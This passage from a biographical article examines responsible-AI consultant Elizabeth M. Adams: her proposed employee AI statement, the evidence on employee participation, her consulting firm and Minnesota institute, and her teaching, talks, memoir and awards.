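| Vision for AI | Why the company chose this use of AI, how it develops and governs the system, and how employees can contribute | Nobody separately |
| Feedback route | A digital platform for ideas and concerns, groups that review policies, and mixed teams that test systems before launch | Corporate affairs, the chief information officer and the head of human resources |
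| Training | Programmes that teach employees enough about AI systems to take a useful part | The heads of human resources and technology |
| Protection from retaliation | An assurance that employees can speak up safely | The head of human resources, the general counsel and possibly employee representatives |

With such a statement in place, the customer-care employee would have known why the company wanted a chatbot and might have helped test it. Training would have covered the customer's likely questions, and the employee would have had a safe place to report any it missed. Adams also suggests something like an employee-run town hall with a formal representative. She does not expect the first version to be perfect, and thinks a company that admits this shows it is willing to improve.

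The statement goes further than her general advice to businesses. *Adams explains how to harness AI's potential*, an apparently earlier article that she signed as a Stanford fellow, lists ten strategies, including employee training, collaboration between departments and an ethics oversight mechanism. In it, she recommended collecting feedback from customers but not from employees, and did not mention retaliation. The interviews may well have changed her mind about what employees need.

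Adams gives responsibility to corporate affairs and the two other executives immediately after describing the feedback route. She may also intend them to be responsible for the vision, but she doesn't make that clear, and she gives the chief executive no part in the statement. The vision needs an owner more than the other parts do, because it is where a company decides whether to use AI for a task.

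Protection from retaliation is the hardest promise to keep. The general counsel owes loyalty to the company, and an employee who reports that the chatbot charges people fees they don't owe has created a legal problem for the company. Employee representatives would make the promise more believable, but Adams includes them only as a possibility. The statement is also voluntary, so an employer's promise to protect its critics is open to the same doubt as a vendor's promise to be fair. In her St. Thomas talk, Adams recalled that Minneapolis had used a software vendor that did not care about AI ethics, and concluded "that's why we need regulation". The two remedies are compatible, though, because a company can publish a statement without waiting for a law.

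The four parts of the statement also omit any commitment on job losses, although Adams opens the article with workers' worries about how long certain jobs will last. Staff who test a chatbot thoroughly may be helping to replace themselves, and a rule against retaliation would not protect them from redundancy.

### Whether participation improves AI

Interviews can show that employees feel left out. Adams also claims that giving employees no way to raise concerns weakens trust, stalls innovation and hinders responsible AI. To support that, she would need to compare companies that include their employees with similar companies that do not, and measure how their systems perform. The abstract of her 2025 talk in Sweden, *From Curiosity to Connection*, refers to "empirical insights into how organizations advance Responsible AI through employee stakeholder engagement". But the interviews mostly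 found that such engagement was missing, so they are weak evidence for what it achieves.

Trust is also a doubtful measure of success. Adams told PTC that customers must be able to trust a system's results because they base decisions on them, and shareholders must be able to trust that the business is operating legally. In 2025 she added that employees who feel safe are more likely to trust their company's AI. But a reassuring statement could raise trust in a chatbot that gives wrong answers, making employees worse at catching its mistakes. A better argument for participation is that employees know things the designers don't, which would hold even if taking part made them more suspicious of the AI.

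Independent research supports Adams's view of the problem more than her remedy. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a paper from a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reports that companies already involve stakeholders in developing AI, but mainly for purposes such as customer value and legal compliance. Several factors discourage companies from involving people in ways that would serve responsible AI, and the paper concludes that established practices largely do not contribute to that goal. A company could therefore set up the platform, review groups and test teams that Adams recommends, but use them only to ask people such as the customer-care employee which features sell.

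Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, is more encouraging. For *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits*, it interviewed people at IBM and at EXL, a data and outsourcing company. It concluded that companies are "better positioned" to make AI work for employees and the business when they pay for dedicated staff, structured ways of listening and frameworks that people can understand. This is close to Adams's view, with more emphasis on money. But interviews at two companies that agreed to discuss their good practice can't show what would have happened without it, and being better positioned doesn't mean that a company has achieved those benefits.

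People who work in the field also support Adams's ideas. AnitaB.org, which promotes women in technology, interviewed 12 AI practitioners for its *Responsible AI White Paper* (2025) and lists inclusion, which covers stakeholder involvement, among its main principles. At a workshop that the US National Academies recorded in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a speaker named Waters urged organisations to train all employees in AI and to use stakeholder input. These sources show that Adams's ideas are common among practitioners, who have good reason to know where projects go wrong, but they include no measure of whether the ideas work.

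A large company could test fairly cheaply whether involving employees improves its AI. It could put customer-care staff on the test teams for half of its new chatbots, chosen at random, and compare the faults each team found before launch and the complaints that followed. The comparison should also include the cost of paying staff for time away from the telephones, since Adams argues that attending to employees' concerns early need not be a "costly roadblock" to a return on AI.

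## Consulting, teaching and writing since the founding of her firm

Adams heads a consulting firm, EMA Advisory Services, which gives her the access to several companies that such a trial would need. None of her biographies gives the firm's founding date. In 2021 the We Are Family Foundation, an American charity that supports young activists, introduced her by her posts at Paravision, Stanford and the United Nations roundtable rather than as the head of a firm. By April 2022 Biometric Update was calling her the chief executive of EMA Advisory Services, so she probably founded it, or at least began working under its name, between those dates.

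Her reasons for founding the firm are not much better documented. The closest thing to an explanation is in the notes for *Dr. Elizabeth M Adams* (2025), an episode of the Minnesota podcast Conversations on Applied AI, which list the firm's launch under the same heading as community involvement in AI. That fits the timing, since she had just finished her work on the Minneapolis campaign.

### How the firm's offer changed

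EMA Advisory sells advice, training and talks, and the subject of all three has changed. In 2021 Adams was helping executives and governments "gain familiarity with AI Ethics guidance and standards", with diversity and inclusion among her main themes. Adams (2022) made "the case for inclusive tech" in *Leadership of Responsible AI*, a keynote for a technology conference in Philadelphia, using examples of AI causing trouble for vulnerable groups. When Nico Grove interviewed her for PTC in November 2022, he introduced her as an adviser on both AI ethics and organisational culture.

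Culture then became her main focus for a while. In December 2023, MPR News' *An ethical, responsible approach to AI* (2023), a public radio interview about deepfakes and other worries, still listed her as chief executive and "Responsible AI advisor". By March 2024 she called herself a "Fractional Chief AI Culture Officer", according to SXSW. A fractional executive works part-time for several companies, so a business that can't justify a full-time post can hire one for a few days a month.

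The firm now presents itself mainly as a way to prepare a workforce for AI. Metro State University's *AI and The Workforce* lists a talk Adams gave in Minneapolis in March 2025 about involving employees in the design of AI. According to a newer Generation W biography, written before her memoir appeared in March 2026, she works with senior leaders and boards on "high-stakes decisions" about AI, ethics and organisational purpose.

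Adams hasn't explained the shift in any of these accounts, but changes in the market are a likely reason. In 2021 a company needed an ethics adviser mostly if it built AI or bought a sensitive system. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employees in almost every office were trying chatbots, and far more executives wanted help. Many American companies also cut back their diversity programmes from 2024, which may have made inclusion harder to sell under that name. She continued to discuss the subject, however. Demry (2026), in *Overview* for the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder, reported that in September 2026 Adams told an audience in north Minneapolis about the racial bias she encountered when she used an image generator for a book project about an African American cowgirl.

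"Readiness" is different from the employee participation that Adams studied for her doctorate, though the two are easily confused. In a readiness programme, employees learn a system that the company has already chosen, whereas participation means that the company listens to employees before it chooses. A firm can sell both, but the executives who pay for the work will usually find readiness more comfortable. The firm's publicity doesn't show how much of each its clients buy. Johnson describes those clients as Fortune 500 companies and other organisations without naming any.

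### The firm's own figures

According to a biography accompanying one of her podcast interviews, Adams has taught more than 7,000 leaders, and her training at various organisations has had an 80% participation rate. Both numbers appear to come from her firm.

The figure of 7,000 is believable. At 40 people a session, it would take 175 sessions, or nearly one a week for four years, and far fewer if the total includes conference audiences. Checking it would require a list of events with attendance at each, and a definition of "leader". It would also help to know whether the total includes online learners. It can't include all of them, because more than 30,000 people had completed her LinkedIn course, *Leading Responsible AI in Organizations*, according to Umeå University's notes to her 2025 talk. LinkedIn could confirm that number from its records.

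The participation rate is harder to interpret because the firm doesn't say which group the 80% refers to. If a company with 5,000 employees invites 500 to a workshop and 400 come, the rate is 80% of those invited but 8% of the workforce. A client's invitation list and attendance records would show how the rate was calculated. Attendance also means little if the employer requires it. Judging whether the training did any good would take different evidence, such as a count of the AI problems that employees reported before and after it.

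### The Minnesota Responsible AI Institute

Adams's second organisation is the Minnesota Responsible AI Institute, where she is chief engagement officer. *Dr. Elizabeth M. Adams*, a profile by the American research and advisory company International Institute for Analytics, names her as the Minnesota institute's founder. She seems to have launched it around spring 2025, because the biography for her Metro State talk that March mentions only EMA Advisory, while the one for her talk in Sweden that spring or early summer lists the institute first.

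Its legal form is unclear, because the biographies do not say whether it is a charity, a company or a name for one of Adams's own programmes. They also name no director, board or other staff. Its legal form could be checked in Minnesota's public register of businesses and non-profits. Nothing suggests that it is a state body, despite the name, so when Adams says that she is "helping the state of Minnesota prepare" for responsible AI, she may mean the state's people and businesses more than its government.

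The institute's main stated activity is training. In the notes to the Swedish talk, Adams says she wants to connect Minnesotans to responsible AI through courses that link "the protection of natural resources to career development". She says this would help the state's economy, and her slogan is that responsible AI equals a better Minnesota.

She appears to have two ideas in mind. The first is that looking after AI resembles managing natural resources, and the podcast notes from Conversations on Applied AI mention "parallels" between the two. Careless users can spoil a shared lake for everyone else, and the same might be true of public trust in AI. The second is that AI has physical effects. Its data centres use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, so a state that wants the jobs must also consider its rivers and power supply.

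The physical argument needs more steps than Adams supplies. A trained manager might save some power by deciding that a task doesn't need AI or that a smaller model would do. But if the data centre is in Iowa or Virginia, this doesn't affect Minnesota's water. Utilities, regulators and elected officials make the decisions that matter most for the state's resources: where companies build data centres, how they cool them and who pays for new power lines. Training could still help by giving residents enough knowledge to question a proposal at a public hearing, which would be close to what Adams's coalition wanted for surveillance technology.

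The part of the argument about jobs is more direct, because a worker who can use and check AI tools is worth more to an employer. Figures on how many people the institute has trained and what work they found afterwards would make it stronger.

Adams also credits herself with two programmes at the institute, a framework called G.U.I.D.E. and a workforce scheme called Career P.A.T.H.S. She says they align an organisation's goals with responsible AI principles and workforce development. G.U.I.D.E. probably deals with the principles. Neither her biographies nor the notes to her talks explain what the letters stand for, so an outsider can't yet compare G.U.I.D.E. with the seven questions she gave PTC or tell what a company using it would do differently.

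### The trade mission to Switzerland and Germany

In November 2025 the institute joined a trade mission to Zürich, Düsseldorf and Berlin led by Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz. The mission aimed to increase exports, attract investment and strengthen ties abroad, according to the *Governor Walz Weekly Briefing* (2025) from the governor's office. The delegates came from medical technology, clean technology, food and agriculture, and higher education, the briefing adds. Red River Farm Network's *Minnesota trade mission targets Switzerland Germany* (2025) reports that there were nearly 70 delegates.

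AI was not one of the listed sectors. In its invitation, *Trade mission will travel to major business centers*, the state asked businesses to apply and offered applicants from other fields a place if there was room. A place on the trip was therefore not an official endorsement of the institute's work. Varilek (2025), the state's commissioner for employment and economic development, does not mention Adams or the institute in *Recapping our Trade Mission to Germany and Switzerland*, but he was writing mainly about manufacturers and the medical trade fair.

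The best independent evidence that the institute took part comes from ZHAW, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, which hosted Gwen Walz, the governor's wife, and part of the delegation in Winterthur. The university named the institute and Minnesota State University, Mankato, as "two other key institutions" in the group. It also introduced the visitors to Switzerland's dual education system, in which apprentices split their week between an employer and a vocational school.

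It is less certain what Adams learned from the trip. AppliedAI, a Minnesota non-profit that runs meetups and the podcast, advertised an evening in St. Paul at which she would explain how developments abroad were "reshaping her vision" for the institute. The announcement was written beforehand, so it gives her topics but not her conclusions. The apprenticeship model may have impressed her, though this is only a guess. It would suit her plans well, since an apprentice at an insurance company, for instance, could learn to check the software that sorts claims while earning a wage.

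### Research in Sweden and teaching in Minnesota

After her doctorate, Adams stayed at Pepperdine as a postdoctoral fellow. In 2025 she was a visiting scholar at Umeå University in Sweden, in the AI Policy Lab led by Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who has written widely on responsible AI. The visit ran from 5 May to 11 June according to one notice from Pepperdine Graziadio Business School, and to 14 June according to another.

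She was to run workshops, meet local organisations and help write a syllabus for a course called "Leading Responsible AI". Both Pepperdine notices describe plans, and neither shows whether the course was ever offered. She did give the talk, in which she traced her path from curiosity about AI bias, through the policy change in Minneapolis and her research on employees, to the new institute. Five or six weeks is enough time to exchange ideas and make contacts, but short for new research.

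The University of Minnesota's instructor page for Adams lists three courses: *Ethical AI and Data Privacy in Business*, *AI Project Management: Leadership & Implementation*, and a special topics course whose subject can vary. The project management course is the closest to her own career.

The ethics course has no prerequisites, so students don't need to know programming. According to the University of Minnesota's *Ethical AI and Data Privacy in Business*, it covers algorithmic bias, fairness, transparency and accountability. It also covers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and how to comply with both when designing and running an AI system. The CCPA lets Californians find out what information a business holds on them, have much of it deleted and stop the business from selling it.

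The legal part teaches students about binding duties, which Adams's voluntary frameworks lack. If a company wanted to train hiring software on ten years of old applications, Adams would usually ask who might be affected and whether the company has ethical principles. Under the GDPR, the company must also have a lawful reason to reuse the applications, and it must limit decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect a person. A manager who knows this can object to a project on grounds that the finance department will take seriously.

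### Talks and podcasts

Adams gave a TEDx talk in 2024 titled *Responsible AI Now for a Just Tomorrow*. She returned to the question of timing on Conversations on Applied AI in November 2025, where one of the topics was why organisations should act "now, not later". Another was the danger of people becoming invisible when AI systems make decisions about them but the designers overlooked them. For example, a job applicant whom a program screens out may never learn that software made the decision, and so has no reason to complain. The company, receiving no complaints, then assumes that there is no problem.

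Nine days later she appeared on another podcast, AI at Work's *The Conversation with Dr. Elizabeth M. Adams*. She and the host, Angela Schultz, discussed care, inclusion and lifelong learning, and what employers and employees can each do to prepare. Adams suggested a method called "Rose, Thorn, and Bud" for balancing optimism with risk. Teachers and designers have long used an exercise of that name, in which the rose is something that works, the thorn is a problem and the bud is a possibility worth developing. For software that summarises meetings, the rose might be the time it saves, the thorn an objection missing from the summary, and the bud a searchable record for people who were away.

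The exercise is good at getting a nervous group to talk, because people are allowed to criticise a tool their manager likes. It doesn't help them decide how much a thorn matters, and a missing objection that might be a nuisance in most meetings could be disastrous in one about safety.

Adams struck the same balance in her latest public remarks, at the September 2026 event that the Spokesman-Recorder's Sister Spokesman series held with a local foundation. She said she wanted Black communities to "leapfrog and actually shape the future", and encouraged people to "play around with" AI and rely on each other while they learned. Demry reported that another speaker, Chuck Hill, worried that restrictions would leave young people behind, while a former teacher in the audience described pupils who had stopped trying because AI could do the work. Adams answered that "we haven't been here before" and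 that nobody has a settled approach yet.

This is consistent with her campaign for a ban on facial recognition. She told Johnson two months earlier that the technology "just wasn't ready", and that everyone should first understand what a tool is for, why they need it and who will monitor it. By that reasoning, she was rejecting one product under poor conditions. Her case was milder than her coalition's, since some of her allies objected to police surveillance however well the software worked.

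### A memoir instead of a framework book

According to Metro State University, Adams was writing a book called "The Worker and Artificial Intelligence" in March 2025. On 13 March 2026, Ema Books published her 198-page memoir, *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence: Choosing Purpose Before Code*. The imprint shares its name with her firm, so she most likely published it herself. She may still publish the book about workers, or she may have changed her mind.

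Adams told Johnson that she "couldn't write an AI framework book" because so much had built up from her own experience in the field that she needed to write about it first. She calls the result a lyrical memoir, one that follows feeling more than chronology. Her model was the Black American science-fiction novelist Octavia Butler, from whom she took the idea that people must write themselves into their own stories. Adams therefore refused to separate her work on AI from her life as a Black woman from St. Paul.

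There is a good argument for writing a memoir instead of a framework book, because a memoir can show why one person noticed a fault that her colleagues had missed. A framework book's checklist would look much the same whoever wrote it. But a memoir can't show that Adams's methods work at other companies, and it doesn't give instructions to readers who want them.

In May 2026 Adams published a 118-page companion, *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence - Leadership Workbook*, through EMA Advisory Services, with exercises for managers and teams. The first question is "Why are we building this?", followed by questions about what problem the project solves, who benefits, who might be affected and how the decision reflects the organisation's values. Several of these repeat what she told PTC in 2022. "Who benefits?" is a useful addition, because a project can make business sense for the company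 and be bad for everyone else. However, a clear purpose does little to settle whether a project should be built, since a company could honestly state that it wants a chatbot in order to employ fewer people.

Adams has also written four children's books. The best known, *Little A.I. and Peety*, is about using technology safely.

### Awards and current roles

Forbes named Adams one of "15 AI Ethics Leaders Showing the World the Way of the Future", a label that most of her later biographies repeat. She won the Leading Individual Award at RAISE in 2022 and the 2025 Thought Leadership in AI Award from She Shapes AI. LinkedIn has named her a Top Voice, its badge for prominent contributors.

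Of her roles, her post at the institute has the most recent confirmation, from the September 2026 event. EMA Advisory was also active in 2026, since it published the workbook in May and Johnson described Adams's advisory work in the present tense in July. An undated University of Minnesota page, written in 2025 or later, lists her as an instructor, so she probably still teaches there, though not necessarily every term.

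Her visit to Umeå ended in June 2025. Her Pepperdine fellowship may also have ended, since neither the university's instructor page nor the author biography for her memoir lists it. AI Speakers Agency still advertises her as Paravision's chief AI ethics adviser, but that post is almost certainly over, since her biographies from 2025 and 2026 omit it.
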